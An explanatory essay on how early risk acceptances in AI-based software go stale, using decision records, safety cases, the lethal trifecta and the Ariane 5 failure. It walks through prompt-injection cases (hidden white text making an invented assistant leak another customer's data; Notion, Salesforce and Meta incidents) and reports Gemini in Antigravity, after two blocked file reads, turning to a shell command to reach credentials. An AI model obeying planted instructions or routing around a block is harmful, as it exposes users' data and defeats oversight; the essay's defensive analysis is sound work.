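# Path dependence of early safety decisions in software that uses AI

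## What is written down when a team accepts a risk

Path dependence means that early choices narrow later ones because changing course gets harder. In software that uses AI models, some of those early choices concern safety. A team preparing a first release usually knows of a few risks it does not plan to remove. It writes down why it accepts them, then ships. A risk acceptance is a decision to go ahead with a known risk because the team judges it small enough under stated conditions.

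After a team accepts a risk, it adds features and switches to more capable models. Either change can remove the condition that made the risk small, while the document on file still lists the risk as accepted. Engineers and safety specialists disagree about what should happen then. Some would leave the decision alone until somebody raises a problem, while others want a rule that makes the team review it whether or not anyone asks. Much of the disagreement depends on what these documents contain and what they leave out.

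### The decision record

A decision record, also called an architecture decision record or ADR, is a short dated document stating one design decision, its context and its consequences. Michael Nygard, a software developer, coined the longer name in a 2011 article. Decision logs are older, as the software author Martin Fowler notes in *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), but Nygard argued for keeping each entry light and focused on the decision. He wanted to help newcomers who find a baffling choice in the code and, without knowing the reasons for it, can only accept or overturn it blindly.

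The invented record below shows the five parts of Nygard's format. It is for a company whose support staff use an AI assistant to summarise customers' emails. The risk is prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in material that an AI model reads, and the model follows them.

> **Title.** ADR 7: No filter on incoming email. **Context.** Any customer can hide a prompt injection in an email. The assistant can only write summaries, and staff read the email itself before they change an account. **Decision.** We will send emails to the model unfiltered and accept the risk of prompt injection. **Status.** Accepted, 4 March 2025. **Consequences.** A hostile email can make a summary wrong but cannot change an account. We have no filter to build or maintain.

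The status line shows only that the team has agreed. A record starts as "proposed", becomes "accepted", and may end as "superseded" if a newer record replaces it. By convention, nobody edits the record once it is accepted, except to mark it as superseded. The second sentence of the context matters most for safety because it contains two assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for a decision or a safety argument to remain sound. The format doesn't label them as assumptions. Fowler suggests noting how confident the team is and which changes in the product's context should make it re-evaluate the decision, but this is writing advice, and a record without such a note is still valid.

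Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that people take "accepted" to mean "true" and "released" to mean "cleared for any use", because organisations keep the evidence and the outcome but often lose the step that connects them. According to Brandes, decision records have no place to record who had the authority to decide, what the resulting status covers, or what it does not establish. ADR 7, for example, does not name who had the right to accept the risk, and a developer who later wants the assistant to read uploaded PDFs could easily cite it as permission.

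More prescriptive forms can have the same gap. Brandes wrote ten questions that a decision record should answer and compared them with the form that online platforms in the EU use to report content they have restricted. The form has no field for four of the questions, including what the decision depends on. Platforms could still have answered these in free text, but only 2 of 25 real statements addressed any of the four. The sample was small, coded by a language model and checked by Brandes, and restricting content is very different from designing software. Still, the result is some evidence that people do not volunteer the conditions of a decision when a form has no field for them.

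### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The nuclear and aviation industries used safety cases long before AI companies took an interest. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that safety cases emerged after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt the older approach of checking a product against fixed design rules. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. Brandes distinguishes a safety case, which a developer writes about a system, from a decision record, which a decider writes about a decision.

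The email assistant's safety case, cut down to a single branch, might look like this:

- **Claim:** Sending unfiltered customer email to the assistant is safe enough for the support desk.
  - **Argument:** A prompt injection can do harm only through a misleading summary, and staff will catch a misleading summary before they act on it.
    - **Evidence:** In a test with 300 hostile emails, the assistant wrote some bad summaries and did nothing else.
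    - **Assumption:** Staff read the original email before they change an account.
      - **Defeater:** Unless the summaries become so reliable that staff stop opening the emails.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step of a safety case. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small drone with the requirement that it can fly safely in current wind conditions, "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". The defeater in the email case develops more slowly and can come true without any change to the code. The test results remain correct but no longer support the claim, because the argument needed an attentive human as well as a harmless assistant. A better model makes inattention more likely, since people check good summaries less. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) classifies this as "contextual doubt",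 meaning doubt about the assumed operating environment, and separates it from doubts about the logic or the evidence.

Safety engineers have practices that make such conditions explicit. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises authors to write each assumption as a single unambiguous statement, so that readers don't miss it in the middle of a paragraph, as they could in ADR 7. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further by having authors search for defeaters and record the ones they have answered, to guard against confirmation bias. Nygard's five headings include no comparable prompt for a team to challenge its own reasoning.

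Some safety cases for AI would include conditions under which they expire. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a whole frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems). Its objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The sketch allows a margin for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, including a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. Once the model's capabilities exceed that margin, the developer must prepare a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sound. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the day, and set out to produce sketches instead.

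The support-desk team also has the difficulty that it did not make the model. Companies that build on frontier models would benefit from a component safety case, which covers the model itself and which they could include in their own argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers do not currently supply these. So the team has to put assumptions about the model in its tree where a supplier's argument should go.

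### Design documents and agent context files

Accepted risks are also recorded in two other places. One is the design document, a longer plan for a whole feature or system, which a team usually writes before building it. It may contain dozens of decisions, and an accepted risk gets perhaps a paragraph, with no status that anyone could change to "superseded". Nygard argued for short records partly on the grounds that nobody reads large documents like this or keeps them up to date.

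An agent context file is a file in a code repository that gives AI coding agents information about the project. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the format called AGENTS.md, which has no required fields. Typical contents are setup commands, code style, testing instructions and security considerations. Its maintainers advise teams to treat the file as "living documentation". A team that follows this advice overwrites old instructions and, unlike with a decision record, keeps no dated account of why they were there. ADR 7 might be reduced to the line "do not add input filters to the mail reader", with no reasons given. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) points out that a context file can also state what must be true before a change is complete, and a team could use that to restate the conditions behind an accepted risk.

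Coding agents also read decision records. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a discussion among 22 practitioners and researchers, some of whom described ADRs as a persistent memory for agents that otherwise forget everything between sessions. A stale record, one still marked as in force although its assumptions no longer hold, can do more harm when agents rely on it, because an agent that takes ADR 7 as settled can build on it many times in an afternoon. Agents also make many choices that are never recorded. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a tool that automatically logs the assumptions behind AI-written code, because the routine ones are too numerous to write up by hand.

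### Path dependence and its three degrees

The idea of path dependence comes from economic history. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which events from long before, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard, which grew out of attempts in the 1860s and 1870s to stop the typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. The industry settled on QWERTY in the 1890s, just as better mechanisms were removing that reason for the layout. David named three causes. Keyboards and typists' training had to match (technical interrelatedness), each layout became cheaper to use as more people used it (economies of scale), and typists could not easily unlearn what they knew (quasi-irreversible investment).

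Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, put the mechanism into a model. In one version, which Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces, the first person to adopt technology A gains 10 and the first to adopt technology B gains 4. Every ten adoptions add 1 to the payoff of A, or 3 to the payoff of B. If *n* people have already adopted a technology, the next one gets

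- from A: 10 + *n*/10
- from B: 4 + 3*n*/10

The two technologies give equal returns at *n* = 30, and at *n* = 90 B returns 31 and A returns 19. But B never reaches either point. The first adopter chooses A because it returns 10 and B returns 4. By the eleventh, A returns 11 and B still returns 4. The gap keeps widening, so each adopter sensibly chooses A and the group ends up with the worse technology.

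Liebowitz and Margolis, the best-known critics of the path dependence literature, thought it conflated several claims. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they distinguished three degrees of path dependence. The first is harmless, as when someone happens to part their hair on the left, keeps doing so for life, and loses nothing. The second is regrettable, because a choice that was right given the information available later turned out worse than an alternative nobody could have known was better. The third is remediable, because people fail to take a better option that is or was feasible. They used video recorders to show how one event can fit any of the three. If VHS and Beta were equally good, VHS's victory was harmless. If Beta later proved better in ways no buyer could have foreseen, VHS's victory was regrettable. If buyers had enough information to know that Beta was better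 and VHS won anyway, the outcome was remediable.

They doubted that the third kind happens much, because anybody who can see the better option can usually profit by steering people to it. For example, the owner of technology B could sell below cost to early adopters and recover the money later. They also disputed the evidence on QWERTY. Puffert reports that they cited studies in which the rival Dvorak layout was only two to six per cent more efficient. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, answered that the three degrees were of limited use to historians and misleading for policy. That may be right about whole economies, but a team with one old document needs to know whether anything can still be done, and the three degrees are a decent way to ask that.

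An outdated risk acceptance can move from one kind of path dependence to another while its text stays the same. At the start, usually nobody would call it a mistake, and ADR 7 was reasonable in March 2025. If the support staff's habits then change and nobody could have noticed, the result is regrettable. But the team wrote the condition down, so it knew what to watch. The error becomes remediable once somebody on the support desk knows that colleagues have stopped opening the emails, and a filter would cost less than the harm it prevents.

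Liebowitz and Margolis would add that if checking every old record takes more effort than the harm from lapsed ones justifies, leaving the records alone is not an error. This is probably the best argument against forcing teams to check. Their optimism about self-correction applies less well to software teams, because nobody on a team earns a profit by reopening ADR 7. In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) also say that less is known about path dependence outside markets.

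### Lock-in and neglect

Several things make an early acceptance of a risk hard to undo, most obviously the code built on it. If the team builds a search index and a weekly report on the assistant's summaries, adding a filter that drops or rewrites email text may break both. AI coding agents could be making such code easier to change. One participant in a discussion that van Heesch and colleagues ran had watched Claude split a component into a separate service "after a few back and forth". They also cite research on the AI code editor Cursor, which found faster development in the short term but more complex code in the long term, so the benefit may not last.

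Later decisions that depend on an earlier one are harder to see. *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, 2026) calls an earlier decision a premise of a later one if reversing the first would force a review of the second. Its example comes from Content Publisher, a British government publishing tool. The tool's ninth decision record has the application store every edition of a document in its own database. This depends on the second record's choice of a local datastore, but the ninth record never mentions the second. Across 60 records from open-source projects, two language models agreed on how to classify 58 premises, of which 16 were similarly implicit. A human who checked 32 premises without seeing the models' labels agreed with them on 30. A team that reverses an old acceptance therefore has to search for the decisions that depend on it as well as make the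 change.

Gohar and colleagues observe that turnover and lost expertise make it difficult to revisit earlier reasoning about defeaters. Whoever inherits ADR 7 can read that staff open the emails but cannot tell whether the author saw them do it or only hoped they would. Accepting AI-assisted decisions without thinking them through has a similar effect even when nobody leaves, and participants in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion called the result cognitive debt. Withdrawing an assumption from a safety case can also mean going back to everyone who reviewed or approved it, which may include an outside reviewer and a board or regulator.

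An outdated acceptance can also survive without any of these costs, simply because nobody looks at it again. Economists use "lock-in" in two senses. Liebowitz and Margolis mean a bad outcome where people know of something better and switching would cost little. David and Arthur, as Puffert notes, mean a stable outcome that nobody can remedy. A cheap fix that everyone knows about and nobody makes is lock-in only in the first sense. For software, it is clearer to follow David and Arthur and keep "lock-in" for decisions that have become expensive to reverse, and to use "neglect" for those that would be cheap to reverse but that nobody looks at.

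A rough test of whether a team is locked into a decision or has just neglected it is to imagine telling the team on Monday that staff no longer open the emails. If a filter is running by Wednesday, the team only needed a reminder. If the filter needs three months of work and a fresh approval, the team is locked in. It might reopen the decision, agree that the old reasoning has failed, and keep the decision anyway, which can be the right choice. The legal scholar Mark Roe, whose categories Liebowitz and Margolis summarise, uses the term "semi-strong" path dependence for paths that are not the best but are not worth fixing.

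A decision that nobody revisits tends to become locked in, because each feature that relies on it makes it harder to reverse. The participants in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion agreed that human oversight should depend on a decision's criticality, meaning its uncertainty combined with the cost of change. The discussion was a single 90-minute session with a largely academic group, but the criterion is sensible. However, the cost of change varies over time. ADR 7 would have scored low on it in March 2025, when the team could have added a filter in a day or two. It would have scored a good deal higher once the search index and the weekly report were running, even though nobody had touched the record.

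## How later features outgrow an accepted risk

A team that accepts a risk has in effect made a comparison and found that

*R*(system, setting) ≤ *L*

where *R* is the expected harm, given what the system can do and where people use it, and *L* is the most harm the team will tolerate. A team may never put a number on either side, and ADR 7 had none. But even an informal judgement covers one system in one setting. When someone changes the system or the setting, the old comparison describes a product that no longer exists, and nobody has made the new one.

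ADR 7 lapsed because people's habits changed. A team can also undo its own acceptance just by continuing to build. Take a second invented company, whose support staff type questions into an AI assistant and get answers drawn from the company's help pages. At launch the team writes this record:

> **ADR 12: Prompt injection in the support assistant.** Status: accepted at launch. The assistant reads only our own help pages, so outsiders cannot add text to what it reads. If someone did, the worst result would be a wrong answer on a staff member's screen. We accept the risk and will not build a filter.

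ADR 12 gives two reasons for accepting the risk, and either one alone would keep the risk small. If one stopped being true, the record would be out of date, but the team would still be right to accept the risk until the expected harm exceeded the limit, which could be months later.

Later changes can invalidate a decision to accept a risk in at least four ways. An old permission can come to allow more than it did, features that are safe separately can become dangerous together, a team can reuse a component in a new setting, and the model can become more capable.

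### An old permission gains new power

An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to identify which customer's project the request comes from. For more than a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Maps and Firebase, its platform for building apps, were not secrets. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon describes how that stopped being true. Leon works at Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials.

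In its Maps documentation, Google told developers to paste the key into the HTML of a web page, where any visitor can read it. In Firebase's security checklist, it told them they could "safely embed" keys "in client code". As the marketing news site PPC Land points out, these instructions were accurate when Google wrote them. The keys identified a project for billing, and a stranger who copied one could do little with it.

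Then Google released the Gemini API, which lets programs use its AI models, and had it accept the same keys. A new key was "unrestricted" by default, meaning that it worked for every API switched on in its project. This made the following sequence possible:

1. A developer creates a key and puts it in a public web page to show a map.
2. Three years later, a colleague switches on the Gemini API in the same project to try out a prototype.
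3. The map key now opens Gemini as well. Google shows no warning and sends no email.

Anyone who copied the key from the page could then read files the project's owner had uploaded to Gemini, run up charges on the owner's account, or use up the quota and stop the owner's service. The key had not changed. The developer who built the map had followed the instructions, and the colleague who switched on Gemini had no particular reason to think about the map.

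Leon's team searched for such keys in the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live ones that Gemini accepted. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. When the researchers tried it, Gemini returned a list of available models. The count is a minimum because the search covered only one crawl of the web and no mobile apps. PPC Land reports that another security firm, Quokka, scanned 250,000 apps and found more than 35,000 different Google keys, though that figure includes keys whether or not they gave access to Gemini.

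Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. In a narrow sense it was, because an unrestricted key is supposed to work for every API in its project. But Google had also told people they could publish their keys. Each rule was reasonable until Gemini made the two incompatible, and someone who checked whether keys worked as designed would have found nothing wrong.

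The researchers objected, and by 1 December had sent examples from Google's own websites. The next day Google reclassified the report from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" and asked for the full list of keys. On 12 December it shared a plan to fix the problem, and in January it formally classified the flaw as a privilege escalation, meaning that a credential had gained powers it should not have. Truffle Security published its findings on 25 February 2026, after the usual 90 days. Firebase updated its checklist a day later, but the advice that keys are not secret still had no caveat about Gemini.

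According to Google's documentation, the Gemini API began blocking long-dormant unrestricted keys on 7 May 2026 and stopped accepting any unrestricted keys on 19 June. New keys from AI Studio, Google's site for developers who use Gemini, are now "auth keys", which have their own identity and work only for Gemini by default. In *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Truffle Security judges that this addresses the core problem. Google also planned to reject all the older standard keys, including restricted ones, in September 2026. It is unclear whether it did so on time, because *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Abbi Labs updated on 29 November, still lists only unrestricted keys as rejected. Firebase announced that from 2 November it would block calls to Gemini through its AI toolkit from apps that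 cannot prove they are genuine, though developers could postpone this until 21 January 2027, according to Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026).

The September step matters because of a clean-up in May 2024, when Firebase restricted the unrestricted keys that it had created automatically. It did not change keys that developers had made themselves. Each restricted key could then call only Firebase's own services and any other APIs that the project had switched on at the time. If a project already had Gemini switched on, its public key would still have been able to call Gemini. Such a key counts as restricted, so the June 2026 rule would not have stopped it.

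About seven months passed between the report and the June cut-off, probably in part because rejecting a key breaks any working app that depends on it. The owner of a family tyre shop in Brazil wrote on Google's developer forum, in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, that a stranger had used the shop's public Maps key to run up a bill of about $14,000, nine days before the cut-off. The owner's logs showed no break-in. Truffle Security passes on reports of larger bills, including one of $1 million, but these are victims' own accounts, and not all clearly involve old map keys.

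Firebase still tells developers that they can include its keys in code, but it now adds that they must never allow Gemini on a key the public can see. In *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, Yankulin writes for Google Cloud that nobody should ever store a key where others can easily see it. Developers therefore have to know which kind of key they hold, but the older kinds all look alike.

A developer who published a map key accepted the risk based on Google's assurance, and Google controlled the condition that made it safe. A review inside the developer's own company would have caught the change only if somebody thought to ask what an old key could now do. The same thing can happen within one company and without AI, as when Boeing gave a flight-control function on the 737 MAX more authority after its initial safety assessment.

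### Safe features become dangerous together

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text. Its operator's instructions, a customer's email and a web page all arrive together, and the model can't reliably tell whose instructions count. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term, described when this becomes most dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one system all three of the following:

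- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to send data out

With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the model collect the private data and send it to an address the attacker chooses. If any one is missing, the attacker can't complete the theft. Willison's example is an email asking somebody's assistant to forward that person's password reset messages and then delete them.

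The trifecta is hard to catch in reviews of single features, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *u*, *p* and *s* equal 1 when the system has untrusted content, private data and a way to send, and 0 when it does not. Data theft by this method is possible only if

*u* × *p* × *s* = 1

When a risk arises only from three features in combination, a reviewer who assesses one feature as if the other two were absent will find no risk. Three reviewers can each do this for a different feature and ship a system that has the risk.

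The support assistant's features outgrow the accepted risk by month 9. From month 3 it reads customers' emails and drafts replies, which staff check and send. It handles one email at a time, so it sees no other customer's data while reading a hostile email. From month 6 it can look up account records, so it can mention in a draft when a parcel will arrive. From month 9 it sends the replies itself.

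Suppose, using invented numbers, that the team tolerates an expected loss of $1,000 a month from prompt injection. At launch, a hostile text gets into the help pages once every 100 months. After month 3, 20 hostile emails arrive every month. The model follows one hostile text in ten. A successful attack costs $50 of staff time while it can only mislead somebody in the office, and $10,000 once it can leak customers' records.

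| Month | New feature | What its own review checks | Parts of the trifecta | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answers from help pages | Are the answers right? | None | $0.05 |
| 3 | Reads customers' emails, drafts replies | Are the drafts accurate and polite? | Untrusted content | $100 |
| 6 | Looks up account records | Can it see only what staff can already see? | Untrusted content, private data | $100 |
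| 9 | Sends the replies | Do they reach the person who wrote in? Is there a limit per hour? | All three | $20,000 |

Every feature passes its review. The reviewer at month 9 tests a few hundred replies, confirms that each one goes to the customer who wrote in, and limits how many the assistant can send. The reviewer finds ADR 12 under "prompt injection", sees that the risk is accepted, and moves on.

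An attacker now writes in as a customer. In the email, the attacker includes a line of white text on a white background, instructing the assistant to look up a different customer and put that customer's address and recent orders in its reply. The assistant does so, and the reply goes to the attacker because, as the reviewer had checked, replies go to the person who wrote in.

The largest proportional increase came much earlier, at month 3, when the expected loss rose by a factor of 2,000 because outsiders could now reach the assistant. That change also made ADR 12's first reason false. The loss was still only a tenth of the limit, so anyone who reopened the record then would have been right to keep the acceptance. They might also have noticed that it now depended on a single reason, that the assistant could do nothing worse than show staff a wrong answer. At month 6 the team added the data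 that an attacker would want, but the expected loss did not change. An alarm set to go off only when the estimated loss passed the limit would not have gone off until the sending feature was ready to ship.

The month 6 row also assumes that the window where staff read the drafts can't load images from the web, which no one in the example has checked. If it can, the assistant can already send data out, because the address of an image can contain the stolen text. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes this happening with Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in May 2026. Its agents could email the user's own inbox without approval, and the emails could include external images, so data could leak when the user opened a message. If the window in the example could load images, ADR 12 would have failed three months earlier than the table suggests.

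Real products have completed the trifecta in a single release. In September 2025, the note-taking company Notion launched agents that could read a team's files and search the web. The next day, Willison shared a report of an attack in which hidden text in a PDF told the agent to find a list of clients and put it into a web address. The search tool, which people don't usually think of as a way to send data out, accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so searching for that address sent the list to the attacker's server.

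An old safeguard can also fail when the new feature does use it. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, let its pages load images only from a list of trusted domains, but one of those domains had expired. Researchers registered it and used a prompt injection to make Salesforce's AI agent send customer data to it in an image address. The list had been a reasonable control while Salesforce owned every domain on it.

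Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a rule that a team can apply to a whole system. In one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The support assistant satisfies the rule at month 6 and breaks it at month 9. The check takes a few minutes and would work even if ADR 12 had never existed, because it depends only on the present system. The rule covers only this kind of danger, and Meta notes that an agent that follows it can still give wrong answers or make ordinary mistakes.

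Human approval may be a weaker substitute than it sounds. Willison reports that Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid developers who were using a coding agent. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. Support staff who approve outgoing emails might read more carefully than developers who have already clicked "yes" many times that day, but the team would have to measure this.

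Meta has since had a damaging failure with its own AI support assistant. On 1 June 2026 Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions were circulating for tricking the bot into resetting Instagram passwords. The bot would add a new email address to an existing account as a standard part of the reset. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that the abuse had gone on for months and worked on accounts without two-factor authentication. Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, traces it to a failure to verify email addresses during the reset. The attackers asked the bot directly instead of hiding instructions in someone else's text, so the attack was simpler than the one on the invented assistant. Still, a bot that takes requests from strangers and can change who controls an account seems to have all three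 properties in Meta's rule.

### A component moves to a new setting

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded less than 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The software that caused the failure had not failed this way on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) is a clear account of how a risk accepted for Ariane 4 was carried over to Ariane 5, where the conditions that had made it acceptable did not hold.

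The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movements. Part of the code aligned the system before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. On Ariane 4, the engineers kept this part running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the crew could restart it quickly and still use a short launch window. A fresh alignment took 45 minutes or more. The feature proved useful once, in 1989.

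The code converted several measurements from one number format to another. If a measurement was too large for the new format, the conversion would fail and the computer would stop. The engineers could protect a conversion against this, but protection took computing time, and they aimed to use no more than 80 per cent of the computer's capacity. They analysed the code and found seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board names one of the three, the "horizontal bias", which depends on how fast the rocket is moving sideways.

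The engineers had judged that *R* was below *L* for Ariane 4, and they were right, because the rocket can't pick up enough horizontal speed in the first 40 seconds of flight to bring the variable near its limit. But the Board found that nobody had fully analysed what values the variable might take if the alignment code was still running after lift-off.

Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. At 36.7 seconds after the start of the main engine's ignition sequence, a variable related to that speed passed its limit and the backup unit's computer stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the active unit stopped for the same reason, because it ran identical software on identical hardware. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer. The main computer treated the numbers as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a nonexistent error,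 which turned the rocket so sharply that it broke apart.

A second assumption, that errors would come from random hardware faults, also failed. The specification required the computer to shut down after any error. This makes sense for such faults because a healthy backup can then take over. But both units will hit a design error at almost the same moment, so the redundancy the engineers had built in gave no protection against it.

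Ariane 5 didn't need the alignment code after lift-off, because it prepared for launch differently, but the project kept the feature "for commonality reasons". The Board presumed this was because it seemed unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. That is usually sensible, but here it meant that the engineers treated leaving the code alone as the cautious choice even though the new rocket was very different.

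The Ariane 5 partners also had several chances to notice the problem. They had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial system, so the supplier never tested the unit against it. The project had planned to include the real units in its full simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software stand-ins instead. The Board considered the arguments for this change technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. The project could have detected the failure on the ground if it had used the real units in the simulations.

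Documentation played a smaller part. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed on which variables to protect, but the Board found no justification for the decision in the source code. The assumption behind it was somewhere in a mass of project documents, "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The Board recommended giving justification documents the same attention as code and finding better ways to keep the two consistent. It also wanted every critical device to come with a declaration of its limits. The Ariane 5 engineers could have checked a line such as "safe only below this horizontal speed" against their own trajectory.

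Software teams reuse components far more often than rocket programmes do. If another department at the invented company copied the support assistant to answer suppliers' questions, it would probably copy ADR 12 along with the code. But the new assistant's "help pages" might be a shared folder that suppliers can edit. Outsiders could then write text that the assistant reads, so the record would be out of date from the first day.

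### The model becomes more capable

Upgrading to a better model may take only one changed line of code, and a supplier can sometimes improve a model without the team changing anything, so there may be no new feature to review. But some safeguards work only because the model isn't good at getting round them.

In November 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity refused by default to open files that a project had marked for exclusion from its shared code. Developers often keep passwords in such files. Willison describes an attack by the security company PromptArmor, which hid instructions in tiny type on a web page for the tool's model, Gemini, to collect the user's credentials. Gemini tried to open an excluded file with two of its tools and was blocked both times. It then reasoned that a shell command might work because it operated at a different level, and set out to print the file that way.

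The flaw in the safeguard had been there from the start, and a block enforced by the operating system would have held however capable the model was. A team that tested the safeguard with a model that gave up after the first refusal would have seen it succeed every time. One demonstration cannot show that an older model would have given up, but growing ability also played a part in an incident during one of OpenAI's evaluations. When a team accepts a risk because a model failed to do something in tests, that decision depends on the model continuing to fail.

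Better models can also reduce an accepted risk. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested current coding agents against 72 prompt injection scenarios. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models running in "auto mode", in which an automatic check replaces most requests for human permission. A colleague at the invented company might well argue that with such a model the support assistant can send emails after all.

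The argument has some merit. At month 9 the assistant stays within the $1,000 limit if the model follows no more than one hostile email in 200 (0.5 per cent). If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and an expected loss of up to about $800 a month. But the attempts were probably not independent, since they came from only 72 scenarios. If each scenario counts once, the true rate could be as high as about 4 per cent, and the expected loss about $8,000 a month. The test also involved coding agents, so the team would need to repeat it with hostile customer emails.

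Willison has a more basic objection to this kind of calculation. He has long argued that stopping 99 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the remaining one per cent and then use it repeatedly. On that view, the calculation shouldn't assume 20 hostile emails a month, because the company might get thousands once an attacker found a wording that worked. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result, and he doubts that any such check could stop an attack in which a malicious software package asks the agent to run an innocent-looking set-up command. He would instead remove one part of the trifecta, usually the way to send data out. For the support assistant, a simple alternative is to let it look up only the account of the customer who wrote in.

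A more resistant model or a narrower lookup would give the team a new reason to accept the risk. The team would then need a new record with its own conditions, and should mark ADR 12 as superseded.

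## Leaving a record in force until it is replaced, or giving it an expiry date

A team can decide in advance how long an accepted risk stays accepted, without predicting what will change. It can let a decision record stand until somebody replaces it, or it can give every acceptance an end date, after which the acceptance lapses unless the team renews it.

### The case for letting records stand

Nygard's format has no field for an end date, so records that use it stay in force by default. Fowler writes in *Architecture Decision Record* that an accepted record "should never be reopened or changed", only superseded. This rule only restricts edits to old records, so a team can still change its mind every week if it writes a new record each time.

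The main benefit of replacing a record instead of editing it is an accurate history. Suppose that in month 3, when the invented support assistant began to read customers' emails, somebody had edited ADR 12 to add "and customer emails" to the list of things the assistant reads. Later readers would think the launch team had considered the risk of hostile emails and accepted it, which it never did. A new record superseding ADR 12 would show what the team believed at launch, what it believed later, and how long each decision was in force.

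Administrative law has a similar principle. Brandes notes that US courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time, and are suspicious of reasons it supplies afterwards. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A convention can't prevent that, but if a team keeps its records in the same repository as its code, as Fowler says is commonly advised, the repository's history will normally show any edit to an old record.

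Letting records stand also saves a team from rearguing old decisions. Many decisions, such as the choice of a database, stay sound for years, and a scheduled review would mostly confirm this. Anyone who wants to overturn a decision must write a new record, which in Fowler's version lists the serious alternatives with their pros and cons. This work deters people who merely dislike the old choice, but not those with a good reason to change it.

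Nygard worried about blind reversal, which is as much a risk for safety measures as for other decisions. Suppose the support assistant can look up only the account of the customer who wrote in. A new developer might find this limit annoying and remove it, unaware that it stops one customer from stealing another's data. A record that explains the limit gives the developer a reason to hesitate.

But Nygard warned that accepting an old decision without understanding it can be a mistake once the context has changed, and that a team which does this too often becomes afraid to change anything. He expected developers who could read the reasons for a decision to notice when changes in the project had made it out of date. Fowler's advice to write down what should prompt a re-evaluation makes this easier, but somebody still has to read the record at the right time.

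### How teams use decision records

Research on open-source projects gives some idea of how likely that is. *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues, 2023) analysed repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found that about half of those with decision records contained only one to five. Where projects used records more systematically, two or more people wrote them over a longer period, and most projects used Nygard's template.

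Buchgeher and colleagues conclude that many projects have tried decision records without fully adopting them. *Context Matters* (2026), a paper on writing such records automatically, takes the same figure as a sign that many projects abandon them after a pilot. Some of these projects may have had few decisions worth recording. But if a team has stopped writing records, it has also stopped superseding them, and any decisions it accepted in the first few will stay marked "accepted" indefinitely.

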